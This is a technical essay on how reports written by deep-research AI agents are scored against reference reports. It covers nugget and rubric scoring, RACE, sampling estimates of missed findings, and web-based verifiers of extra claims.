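# Crediting correct findings that a reference report does not contain

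## How reports are scored against a reference, and what happens to a finding it lacks

A deep research agent uses a large language model to answer an open question by searching the web over many steps and then writing a report with citations. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides this work into four stages: planning, developing sub-questions, exploring the web and generating the report. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) concede in *DeepResearch Bench*, a benchmark of 100 research tasks from domain experts, that a definitive ground truth for a complex research question is almost impossible to establish. Benchmark builders and the people who train these agents therefore prepare one good report in advance, or a list of the findings that a good report should contain, and grade every other report against it.

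This prepared text, whether a full report or a list of findings, is called the reference report. A claim is one checkable statement in a report, usually about a sentence long. A claim with the same content as an item in the reference is a matched claim, and any other claim is an extra claim, whether true or false. An extra claim that is true and useful for the question asked is an extra finding. Two competent researchers working separately on the same question will seldom report the same findings, so extra findings are a normal product of good work. Every scorer that uses a reference treats them in some way, even if only by default.

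### Nuggets, rubrics and rewards

The method goes back to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the 2003 question answering track included factoid, list and definition questions. Definition questions call for free text, which cannot be scored by comparing strings, so an assessor wrote a list of nuggets, each a fact that a good answer should contain. The assessor marked a nugget as vital if a response had to contain it to be good, then noted which nuggets each system's response contained.

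Recall, the share of the reference's items that a report contains, can be calculated directly from such a record. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Ellen Voorhees concluded that people agree well enough on the basic concepts of a definition to make recall computable. She found precision "more problematic" and used the length of a response in characters as a crude approximation, which still correlated with people's judgement of which definitions were good. Precision is harder to measure because it requires more than the list of reference items. Somebody also has to count everything else in the response and decide how valuable it is.

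Language models have since reduced the human work this method requires. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) revives it for systems that retrieve passages and write an answer of up to 400 words from them. GPT-4o reads the passages that a grader marked relevant, ten at a time, and keeps revising a list of at most 30 short nuggets. It then labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the pipeline keeps the first 20. Finally, GPT-4o decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

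One of their examples shows how a claim becomes extra. Asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, GPT-4o wrote that rulers and merchants developed new routes to avoid those who refused to cooperate. None of the three nugget lists for this question includes that claim. A retrieved passage contains nearly the same statement, but the NIST assessor gave the passage a relevance grade of 0, and the pipeline takes nuggets only from passages graded 1 or higher. The choice of list also affects the answer's score. GPT-4o judged that the answer fully supported four of the nine vital nuggets on its own list, a score of 0.44. On the list that NIST assessors edited and marked by hand, the same answer has one of six vital nuggets, a score of 0.17.

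A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, specific to one question, that a judge model applies to a report. ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 questions, has about 7.5 such items per question and takes its factual criteria from survey papers, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question with a reference answer in front of it. In the simpler of their two ways of scoring, the result for a response is

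score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.

Gunjal and colleagues tell the model that writes their rubrics that the reference is "an ideal response but not necessarily exhaustive", and its criteria do sometimes go beyond the reference. In one chemistry example, the reference is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene, and most of the rubric's seven criteria require reasoning that the sentence lacks. But a true and useful statement that meets none of the criteria still adds nothing to the score. References are still worth using. On a 1,000-prompt part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from physicians, a model trained on rubrics written with a reference scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% when the rubrics were written without one.

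In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward, which training tries to increase, and the model being trained is called the policy. In a common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the policy writes several reports on the same question (Gunjal and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt) and the judge scores each one. The update then makes reports that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

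Only differences between reports on the same question count in this procedure, which affects how far nugget scores can be trusted as rewards. Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic with mostly manual scoring over 21 topics and 45 runs. The two methods ranked whole systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.783 (a rank correlation where 1 means the same order). Within single topics, tau averaged only 0.518. Nugget scores may therefore be good enough to rank systems but still be a rather noisy guide to which of 16 reports on one question is best.

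### Four treatments of an extra claim

A scorer can ignore an extra claim, penalize it, credit it after a check, or leave it to a judge who sees both reports.

A score based only on recall ignores extra claims. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) explicitly evaluates only recall. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter case. Its benchmark tests whether a model can ask good clarifying questions before a search. For each of 518 queries derived from real Baidu searches, the researchers run a search agent called WebDancer once on the full query, extract nuggets from the sources it retrieved, weight them from 1 to 3, and freeze the list. They then run WebDancer again on a query that another model has rewritten from a vague version and the answers to one, two or three clarifying questions. A judge model marks each nugget as fully covered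 (1), partly covered (0.5) or not covered (0), and the score is the weighted average times 100.

The prompt for this judge includes the rule "Do not award credit using external knowledge or what should be true." The rule is useful because without it, a judge that knows a nugget is true might mark it as covered even though the answer never mentions it. Extra findings go uncredited for a different reason, which is that the judge is asked only about nuggets on the list. If the second run finds a correct fact that the first run missed, the judge has nowhere to record it. False statements carry no penalty either, and even an answer that contradicts a nugget gets the mark "none", the same as an answer that doesn't mention it.

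This hardly matters for Huang and colleagues, who need a fixed target for comparing clarifiers. But if the same formula were used as a reward for report writing, it would neither reward the policy for findings outside the list nor penalize it for errors. Recall also doesn't limit length. In the 2024 TREC runs, longer answers generally contained more of the vital nuggets, and only the 400-word cap kept answers from growing longer.

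That worry about padding is the usual reason for adding reference precision, the share of a report's claims that match the reference. Any claim missing from the reference lowers this share by the same amount, whether it is a discovery or a fabrication. Voorhees's measure of length was a milder form of this penalty, since it counted an extra finding's characters against the system however good the finding was.

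Reference precision treats absence from the reference as a fault. Verified precision is instead the share of a report's claims that a verifier, which can be a model, agent or person, finds true after checking outside sources. Besides their main score, Du and colleagues have one that counts the statements supported by the cited pages and uses no reference. Some designers also add accepted extra findings to the rubric so that later reports can earn credit for them.

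The main score of DeepResearch Bench leaves the matter to a judge who sees both reports. Du and colleagues call it RACE, for "Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation". First a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sets weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability to suit the task, and writes several weighted criteria under each of these headings. It does so from the task alone, without sight of the reference. Then it receives the target report and the reference together and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted sum of the marks is a report's intermediate score S, and the final score is

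RACE = S(target) / (S(target) + S(reference))

A report exactly as good as the reference therefore gets 0.50, or 50 on the scale of the published tables.

Under RACE, an extra finding can raise a report's score, but not by much. It can do so because the criteria come from the task and the judge isn't limited to what the reference contains. Suppose both reports score 8, and an extra finding raises the target by two points on one criterion, which has a weight of 0.15 within a dimension weighted 0.30 (the examples in Du and colleagues' prompts use weights of this size). The target's intermediate score rises by 2 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.09, and its final score goes from 0.500 to 8.09/16.09, or 0.503. The judge may also mark the reference down for lacking the finding, which adds a little more. All of this assumes that the finding fits one of the criteria.

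A more serious weakness is that the judge has little basis for telling a true extra claim from a false one. Du and colleagues remove citations, links and reference lists from the reports before judging because, they say, long citation formats interfere with the scoring. That leaves the judge with only the task, the two reports, the criteria and its own background knowledge, so a plausible false claim may well score as high as a correct finding that the reference lacks.

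RACE shows the judge a reference because Du and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a judge who reads reports one at a time tends to give them all high marks. They then tested RACE on 50 Chinese tasks, with four agents writing reports and three experts rating them for each task. RACE preferred the same report as the experts in 71.3% of pairs with the reference and 66.6% without it, while the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. The reference therefore helps, but the experiment measured overall preference, and a judge could do well on it while treating findings the reference lacks quite differently from an expert.

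These references also carry no special authority, because Du and colleagues selected them from reports generated by the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* mistakenly describes them as expert reports. The same Google product came top of Du and colleagues' table of agents with 48.88, where 50 would mean equality with the reference, and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 46.98. When such a reference lacks a finding, we can infer only that one commercial agent did not report it on one occasion.

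A judge's freedom to credit extra findings also depends on its instructions. In one of their baselines, Gunjal and colleagues had a judge rate each response from 1 to 10 by how well it compared to the reference. Those instructions give a judge of this type less room to credit an extra finding than RACE's criteria do, since a judge that follows them closely will look first for what the reference contains.

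### Two reports to score

An invented example helps compare these treatments. The reference has 10 findings. Report A makes 8 claims, each matching a different finding. Report B makes 12 claims, of which 6 match different findings, 5 are extra findings and 1 is false. F1, the usual way to combine recall and precision in one number, is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

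| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8 | 12 |
| Matched claims | 8 | 6 |
| Extra findings | 0 | 5 |
| False claims | 0 | 1 |
| Recall | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Reference precision | 8/8 = 1.00 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

If the reference's findings are all true and useful, a reader learns 8 such things from A, and 11 from B along with one error. Yet A scores higher on every measure in the table, leading by 0.20 on recall and 0.34 on F1.

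## Finding the extra claims and estimating how much the reference misses

In the comparison of reports A and B, B's 12 claims were already sorted. With a real report, a scorer has to split the text into claims, match each one to the reference and classify those that don't match. Some will be extra findings, some errors in the report, and quite a few errors in the matching. A designer who knows the proportions can estimate how much the reference misses.

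### Splitting a report into claims

The number of extra claims depends on how large a claim is. A worked example by Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, shows this well. A reporter wants to know when the films *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the record as the highest-grossing film, and what brought audiences back to cinemas. The reference report has five sentences, one of which says that *Endgame* replaced *Avatar* in 2019. The machine-written report has 16. Its second sentence says that *Endgame* overtook *Avatar*, with box office revenue of $2.787 billion. Here is that sentence split two ways:

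| Split | Claim | In the reference report? |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | *Endgame* overtook *Avatar* and earned $2.787 billion | No |
| Two claims | *Endgame* overtook *Avatar* | Yes |
| | *Endgame* earned $2.787 billion | No |

If the sentence is kept whole, it counts as an extra claim, although half of its content is in the reference. Splitting it gives one matched claim and one extra claim, which raises its reference precision from 0 to 1/2 without any change to the report.

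Large claims can also hide extra findings. A later sentence in the same report links *Avatar*'s re-release in China to the pandemic, which delayed many new films and left room for *Avatar*. The assessor matched this sentence to the nugget about the re-release. That match is correct but incomplete, because the reference report doesn't mention the pandemic, and a scorer that works with whole sentences will miss the addition.

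Very small claims, by contrast, lose their context. The only claim in the report's third sentence is that "this achievement" was announced in July 2019. It matches the reference if the splitter names the achievement, but otherwise it is wrongly counted as an extra. A sensible rule is to split until each claim could be true or false on its own, replace every pronoun with what it stands for, and apply the same procedure to the reference and all the reports.

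### Matching claims to the reference

Strict matching produces many false extras. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives an example in which the answer key has "8 September 2010", the model writes "September 8, 2010" within a sentence, and string comparison finds no match. Such comparisons often reject correct answers but rarely accept wrong ones.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how many correct answers an answer key misses. They collected 1,490 different answers from 12 models to 301 questions of a popular benchmark. Two people judged every answer, with a search engine if they wanted one, and a third settled the 202 cases where they disagreed. The judges accepted 493 answers that did not match the key. Of these, 50.3% had the same meaning as an answer in the key and 15.0% were more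 or less specific, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960", so about two-thirds were restatements or close to it. The closest to extra findings were the 20.6% that came from questions with several acceptable answers, of which the key listed only some. For instance, a model asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States can correctly name the Postal Service even if the key doesn't list it.

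A language model matches answers much better than a string comparison does. With GPT-4 as the judge, the number of wrongly rejected answers fell from 493 to 137. But questions with several acceptable answers improved less, and the remaining wrong rejections on them still amounted to more than 10% of the original 493. A better matcher removes restatements from the unmatched claims, but it can't match a claim to an item that the reference lacks.

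Looser matching also lets errors through. Kamalloo and colleagues examined 86 answers that people had judged incorrect, all from InstructGPT without examples in its prompt, and found content that no source supported in 47 of them. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of these 47, and GPT-4 accepted 9. The judging prompt contained the answer from the key and the question of whether the candidate was correct, which mixes whether the answer matches the key with whether it is true. A scorer for reports should assess the two separately. For each claim, the matching prompt can list the closest reference items and have the judge decide whether the claim has the same content, adds detail, conflicts with them or concerns something else.

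Mayfield and colleagues point out that if "June" is an acceptable answer and the correct date is 26 June, the list of answers must also include "26 June". Otherwise a matcher cannot tell the correct date from an incorrect one such as 12 June.

### Sorting the leftover claims

The claims that the matcher leaves unmatched fall into five kinds. The examples below are for the question about the two films. The last comes from the machine-written report, and the others are invented.

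| Kind | How to recognize it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed restatement | The reference has the same content in other words | *Avatar* lost its record in 2019 |
| Contradiction | It conflicts with an item of the reference | *Endgame* took the record in 2017 |
| False claim | It conflicts with no item, but outside sources show that it is wrong | Marvel Studios made both films |
| True but useless claim | It is correct but doesn't help to answer the question | *Avatar* takes place on a moon called Pandora |
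| Extra finding | It is correct and helps to answer the question | Pandemic delays to other films gave *Avatar* an opening |

Testing for the kinds in this order saves work, because finding restatements and contradictions requires only the report and the reference, while checking truth requires outside sources and assessing usefulness requires a judgement about the question. Missed restatements should be counted with the matched claims, since they were never extra.

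Claims that contradict the reference need their own category because the reference may be wrong. In Kamalloo and colleagues' data, the answer key gave "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the correct answer is "Mestizos". A scorer that counts every contradiction as a false claim would penalize a model for answering correctly. Which side is right should be decided when the reference is revised.

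### Estimating the loss from a sample

A test set of a few dozen reports can leave hundreds or thousands of claims unmatched. Checking them all takes a lot of work, but a random sample is enough to estimate the proportion of each kind. Suppose a set of reports contains 2,000 claims and the matcher matches 1,200 of them. The designer draws 100 of the remaining 800 at random and has them checked against outside sources. The checkers find 22 missed restatements, 6 contradictions, 14 false claims, 28 true but useless claims and 30 extra findings.

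The estimated share of extra findings is p = 30/100 = 0.30. With a sample of n claims, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/100) = 0.30 ± 0.09

or 21% to 39%. If one repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. The formula works poorly when p is close to 0 or 1. If none of the 100 claims were an extra finding, it would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, a common alternative, would run from 0% to 3.7%. For the case of 30 in 100 the Wilson interval is 22% to 40%, so the choice hardly matters there.

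Scaling the sample results to all 800 leftover claims gives an estimate of 240 extra findings, with a range of 168 to 312. If 22% of the leftovers are restatements, about 176 of them should count as matched, which raises the number of matched claims from 1,200 to 1,376. Assuming that all the matched claims are true and useful, the reference lacks 240 of 1,616 true and useful claims, or 15%. Accounting only for the uncertainty in the number of extra findings, this figure is between 11% and 18%. The 15% estimate understates what the reference misses, because the sample cannot include findings that appear in none of the reports.

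Whether 100 claims are enough depends on the decision to be made. An interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points around 30% requires about 323. Ten claims from each of ten questions also contain less information than one claim from each of 100 questions, because a reference that misses one finding on a question has probably missed others. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per question and ρ is how strongly claims on the same question resemble one another. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the interval for 100 claims widens from 21–39% to about 18–42%. Spreading the sample over many questions therefore takes less work than enlarging it to narrow the interval.

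Two precautions matter more than the exact formula. The checkers should not know which system wrote a claim, as in the work of Kamalloo and colleagues, and a designer who wants to compare systems needs a separate sample for each. A 15% loss that falls equally on all systems lowers their scores but changes their ranking little, whereas a loss that falls mostly on one system can put it below a worse one.

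### Sources missing from a survey's bibliography

The same problem arises when a scorer compares sources instead of claims. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from published, peer-reviewed survey papers. It extracts the works cited in each survey's text, has a language model write a research question to which the survey would be the ideal answer, and gives the question to an agent. Its 100 prompts were selected from 678 surveys. The scorer opens the links in the agent's report, uses a model to identify the scholarly articles among them, and compares their titles with the survey's list of cited works. Precision is the share of the agent's references that appear on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the agent cites.

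Other measures in ReportBench don't depend on the survey. A model checks whether the cited pages support the statements that cite them, and two Gemini models with web access vote on the statements without citations. Li and colleagues report these averages for two commercial products, which they tested in July 2025:

| | OpenAI Deep Research | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| References per report | 9.89 | 32.42 |
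| Precision | 0.385 | 0.145 |
| Recall | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| Cited statements that agree with the source | 78.87% | 72.94% |
| Uncited statements judged correct | 95.83% | 92.21% |

Low recall is almost unavoidable here because the surveys cite 153 works on average. A report with ten references can reach a recall of only about 0.07, even if the survey cites all ten. Li and colleagues therefore treat recall as a secondary measure.

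Precision is harder to interpret. The averages imply that a Gemini report has roughly 5 references that are on the survey's list and 28 that are not, compared with 4 and 6 for OpenAI. Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini generates too many citations. They may be right, but the comparison can't establish this, because a relevant paper that the survey's writers overlooked or had no room for counts the same as an irrelevant one. Checking a sample of the unmatched references for relevance would help. If 30% of each product's unmatched references were relevant, precision would rise to about 0.57 for OpenAI and 0.40 for Gemini, so OpenAI would still be ahead, but by less. If the relevant share were much higher for Gemini, the order could change.

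A cited paper newer than the survey also counts as a miss. This is fair in ReportBench because every prompt sets a cutoff date that matches the survey's last update, so an agent that cites later work has ignored an instruction. But using the method without the cutoff, for questions about the current state of a field, would penalize agents for citing newer papers, and the penalty would grow as the survey aged.

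### Correct claims outside the key

Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, face the problem directly. Their benchmark, LiveDRBench, has 100 tasks such as finding a material with certain measured properties or listing all films that meet several criteria. The answer is a list of claims, each of which may have subclaims that support it. The scores are

precision = Σ wᵢsᵢpᵢ / number of claims in the answer

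recall = Σ wᵢsᵢrᵢ / number of claims in the key

Here sᵢ measures claim i's agreement with the key (usually 0 or 1), pᵢ and rᵢ are the precision and recall of its subclaims (both 1 if it has none), and wᵢ is an optional weight. A correct claim with only wrong subclaims therefore scores zero. If an agent names the right material but the wrong source paper, Java and colleagues assume that it may have remembered the answer instead of finding it. On the materials tasks, OpenAI's agent had an F1 of 0.735 for the papers and 0.504 for the materials, but only 0.314 when both had to be right.

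In these formulas a correct claim outside the key has sᵢ = 0, so it lowers precision as much as a false one. Java and colleagues also propose a stricter version that uses the lowest claim score instead of the average, so a single correct claim missing from the key would reduce precision to zero.

To deal with this defect, they checked every claim from every tested system by hand before calculating the scores, and added the correct ones to the key. GPT-4o then scored all the systems against the enlarged key. With categories weighted by their number of tasks, OpenAI's agent had a precision of 0.629, a recall of 0.519 and an F1 of 0.550. Perplexity's F1 was 0.331 and Gemini's was 0.236.

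This makes the key about as fair as it can be to the systems in the study. It helps a later system less, because a correct claim that none of the earlier systems made still counts as wrong until somebody checks it. There are probably many such claims, since agents miss many of the necessary searches and this method can't add what none of them searched for. In slides for a 2026 conference, Java and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent covered 66.0% of the search queries necessary for the tasks, Perplexity's 52.0% and Gemini's 46.8%.

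Answers are also easier to check in LiveDRBench than in open-ended reports, because its checkers only have to establish correctness. When a task asks for all the films that meet certain criteria, any film that meets them is a useful answer.

Mayfield and colleagues chose not to penalize supported sentences that match no nugget. In their framework, an assessor writes nuggets as questions with acceptable answers and ties each answer to the documents in a fixed collection that contain it. Each sentence of a report then has one of eight outcomes. A sentence loses credit if the document it cites doesn't support it. A supported sentence gains credit if it answers a nugget. If it answers none, the scorer ignores it, leaving it out of the denominator of precision.

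In the report about the two films, 5 of the 16 sentences receive credit. The scorer leaves out the other 11: two supported sentences that match no nugget, five that need no citation, and four that lack a citation but carry no penalty in the example. Precision is 5/(16 − 11) = 1.0. If the two supported sentences had counted as errors, precision would have been 5/7, or 0.71. Recall is 3/5 because three of the five credited sentences answer the same nugget, which counts only once.

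The rule exists because nuggets are an assessor's opinion of what matters, and another reasonable person might have listed a sentence that the assessor left out. Mayfield and colleagues expect a length limit to stop systems from adding sentences in the hope that one matches. The rule clearly improves on reference precision because it protects an extra finding from a penalty. But it treats the finding exactly like a true but useless sentence, so a system gains nothing by looking for extra findings. The rule also assumes that the documents in the collection are truthful, which nobody can assume about the open web.

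### Earlier versions of the problem

Researchers in information retrieval have long worked with incomplete judgements. In a traditional TREC evaluation, assessors judge only the pool of documents that the participating systems rank near the top, and the scoring normally treats all other documents as irrelevant. A later system may find relevant documents that nobody has judged. In 1998 Justin Zobel tested how much this affects scores. For each participant, he removed the relevant documents that only it had contributed, then rescored it as if it had not been part of the pool.

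In *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population*, Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues (2017) found a more severe form of the same fault. Knowledge base population systems read a large collection of documents and extract relations between people, organizations and other entities. A correct relation outside the pool lowered a new system's score instead of just earning no credit, which led to a significant bias against new systems. Their remedy, on-demand evaluation, is to judge a sample of each new system's output when it arrives. Importance sampling draws some items more often than others and corrects for this in the calculation, so that a limited number of checks gives a more precise estimate.

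The bias becomes severe when the key has just one item. MS MARCO, a collection for testing passage search, has 6,980 queries in its development set, and 94% of them have a single passage marked as relevant. Assessors chose that passage from ten candidates and were not told to find the best one. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) compared the marked passage with the top passage from a ranking system that then stood 30th on the public leaderboard. The two differed for 5,112 queries. Crowd workers saw both passages side by side and preferred the system's in 58.6% of these cases.

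For 500 queries, Arabzadeh and colleagues then collected the top passages from 11 systems, had workers compare them in pairs, and made the winners the new key. A hypothetical system that always put the originally marked passage first would score 1.0 on the old key but 0.332 on the new one, where the 11 real systems score between 0.467 and 0.583. The system that ranked third on the old key ranked first on the new one. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022), a follow-up with systems from TREC 2021, again found only a weak relation between the original labels and people's preferences, with a Kendall's tau below 0.5.

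These preferences are noisy, and the workers judged which passage answered the question better without checking whether the passages were true. The new key could also have favoured the systems that supplied its passages. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested this for one system that had gained a lot by recalculating the key without that system's passages. The system's relative improvement remained.

In question answering, exact match with an answer key can deny some systems much more credit than others. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, replacing exact match with human judgement raised the score of InstructGPT without examples from 12.6% to 71.4%, but raised that of DPR, an older system, only from 45.9% to 58.8%. InstructGPT with examples rose from 33.9% to 75.8%, overtaking the best system by exact match, which rose from 53.2% to 73.1%. The models that wrote freely lost the most credit under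 exact match, largely because their wording differed from the key. A policy that develops its own style during training could lose credit in the same way.

Reference reports have the same bias against findings their makers did not anticipate, and Zobel's test applies to them almost unchanged. Suppose a reference combines 60 findings from several agents. Agent X reports 30 of them, including 6 that no other agent found, and agent Y reports 27, all of which other agents also found. X has a recall of 0.50 and Y has 0.45. Without X's 6 unique findings, the reference has 54 items, so X scores 24/54 = 0.44 and Y scores 27/54 = 0.50. If X had been evaluated after the reference was complete, it would have scored below Y because the reference would have lacked those 6 findings.

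The older remedies work less well for reports. Assessors can in principle judge every passage in a search collection, but there is no limit to the number of true statements about a topic. MS MARCO can keep one best passage per query and replace it when a better one appears, but a new finding in a report usually adds to the earlier ones rather than replacing them. A short answer is also right or wrong by itself, whereas the value of a claim depends on the question and on what else the report contains. Even Zobel's test can make a reference look more complete than it is if the agents share a base model or a search engine, because they will then tend to find the same things and few findings will be unique to any one of them.

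## Checking whether an extra claim is true

A reference report can show that a claim is extra, but not whether it is true. To find that out, a verifier has to consult other sources. In a source check, it reads the page cited for the claim to see whether the page supports it. In a literature check, it judges whether the claim is true given everything else researchers have published on it. Many scorers do only the source check because it requires reading one page, while a literature check may require reading dozens.

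### Supported by its source, but disputed

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the two checks can disagree. SciFact, a benchmark that pairs scientific claims with abstracts of papers, includes the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The paired abstract reports a relative risk of 0.83 for current users compared with non-users, and SciFact marks the claim as supported. But that finding dates from 2011. Newer studies, including one from 2024, followed patients for longer, accounted for cumulative exposure, and found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A verifier that reads only the abstract will accept the claim, but Huang and colleagues' verifier searched the later literature and rejected it.

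Its rejection is debatable. The newer studies also count conditions such as hypertension, so they don't directly refute a claim about serious events, and "disputed" would be a fairer verdict than "false". A report could pass both checks by stating that a 2011 study found no increase in serious events and that later studies found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease.

A claim can also pass a source check and still be wrong when it cites a source at second hand. One report in the study said that researchers had proposed training special reward models to evaluate long texts, and it cited a 2025 paper. That paper does attribute the proposal to an earlier work, but the earlier work trains no such model and uses existing language models as judges.

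A claim can also fail the source check when much of its content is right. Another report stated that PILLAR, a 2024 trial, had found that 75% of US participants preferred an injection to daily pills for preventing HIV. The press release it cited doesn't mention PILLAR, which was still running at the time. The sentence is therefore false, but other studies have found similar preferences, and the finding would have been correct if the report had named and cited the right study. A scorer should record whether a claim is true separately from whether its source supports it, because a true claim with a bad citation needs a better citation, whereas a false claim should be removed.

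### Early verifiers

FActScore (2023) splits biographies written by language models into short facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) uses Google Search instead, sending several queries for each fact and judging it from the returned snippets. VeriScore (2024) also searches the web, but it first sets aside unverifiable statements and handles the rest in a single pass.

These methods work best for facts that a single sentence can settle, such as a date of birth. Claims in research reports are often broader, and the evidence for them is spread across one or more papers. According to Huang and colleagues, verifiers that rely on snippets often label a claim "unsupported" when a search returns no matching sentence.

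### Tracing uncited claims to an earlier citation

Writers rarely repeat a citation after every sentence that depends on it. In the reports analysed for *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks, only 62.5% of the claims that needed outside evidence had their own citation. A source check limited to claims with their own citation would therefore skip more than a third of the claims it should examine.

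DEER's verifier gives a language model the whole report and has it extract claims from 20 sentences at a time. The model notes where the evidence for each claim is. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a passage on solar cells:

| Claim | Where the evidence is | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-junction solar cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories | A citation in the same sentence | Checks the cited page |
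| The increase comes from layering different semiconductors | An earlier sentence in the paragraph | Checks the page cited there |
| Higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need | The previous paragraph | Checks the page cited there |
| The panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane | Nowhere in the report | Doesn't check the claim |

Two further types, summaries of the report's own content and statements that need no citation, also go unchecked.

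For an uncited sentence, the model identifies the earlier sentences that it depends on. The set of sources to check is then

V(s) = C(s) ∪ ⋃ C(r)

where C(s) is the set of sources cited in sentence s, and r runs over the sentences that s depends on. The verifier downloads these pages, cuts them into pieces of about 1,000 tokens, selects the two pieces most relevant to the claim, and decides whether they support it. Tracing citations in this way extends the check to about 91% of the claims that need outside evidence. The checking step costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims.

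The tracing sometimes chooses the wrong citation, with a precision of 0.71 on 131 uncited claims. Han and colleagues consider the method robust to such mistakes because the verifier accepts a claim only if the page actually supports it. This prevents false claims from being accepted because of a wrong citation, but a true claim that inherits the wrong page can still get the verdict "not supported".

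Extra findings are especially at risk of rejection here because many are conclusions that the report draws from cited facts. The claim about land, for example, is a reasonable inference, but a page on laboratory efficiency may well not mention land, and the verifier would then reject the claim.

The conference slides for *DEER* label the hurricane claim "Not verifiable", which is true only in the sense that the report contains no source for it. A person or an agent that searches the web could still look for test results.

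### Searching for evidence beyond the report

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such an agent for *DeepResearchEval*. A model first divides the report into parts. From each part, the agent picks out the main statements it can verify, especially those about numbers, events, dates, places and people. It checks them by searching Google, opening pages and reading Wikipedia articles, for up to 30 rounds. It also receives the research task and the surrounding text to help it interpret each statement.

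The agent labels each statement Right, Wrong or Unknown, and must record its reasoning and the passages it relied on. A statement is Right if reliable sources support it, and Wrong if they contradict it or if it mixes accurate and inaccurate content. It is Unknown if the agent found too little evidence or could confirm only some of the details. The agent can investigate a statement whether or not the report cites a source for it.

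Four experts annotated 80 statements, and the agent agreed with them on 73%. Another expert, working with GPT-5.2, re-examined 20 of the disagreements and sided with the agent in 70% of them. The agent may therefore be more accurate than the 73% agreement suggests, although an expert who uses one language model is not a fully independent judge of another.

DeepFact-Eval, the verifier of Huang and colleagues, reads more of each source. It works in five steps:

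1. It reads the entire report to establish the context of the claim.
2. It writes up to five broad queries that cover different parts of the relevant literature.
3. It retrieves documents through Google Search and has a smaller model summarize them.
4. It asks detailed follow-up questions about each document, to recover facts that matter for the claim but are missing from the summary.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it returns to the second step for another round, up to two rounds in total, and then gives a verdict with reasons.

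DeepFact-Eval checked, for example, the claim that exact match and F1, two measures common in short-answer question answering, become less applicable as answers grow longer. It split the claim into two parts. It found papers that use the measures for short answers, then others that report a weak correlation between such measures and human judgement of long answers, and accepted the claim. The verdict relied on several papers, so a search for one matching sentence could easily have failed.

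Huang and colleagues compared verifiers on 621 claims from 15 reports. For the final results they merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into one class, "unsupported". DeepFact-Eval was 83.4% accurate, 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE and 14.3 higher than GPTResearcher, an open-source research agent that they adapted as a verifier.

Accuracy combines two rates that a designer needs separately, the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The former is the recall that Huang and colleagues report. The latter follows approximately from their figures:

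unsupported claims accepted ≈ recall × (1/precision − 1) × 0.6/0.4

where precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, and roughly 60% of the test claims are supported. For DeepFact-Eval this gives 0.882 × (1/0.857 − 1) × 1.5 = 0.22. All the verifiers in the table use GPT-4.1:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
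| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 19% | negligible |
| GPTResearcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 74% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | about 41% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 22% | $1.16 |

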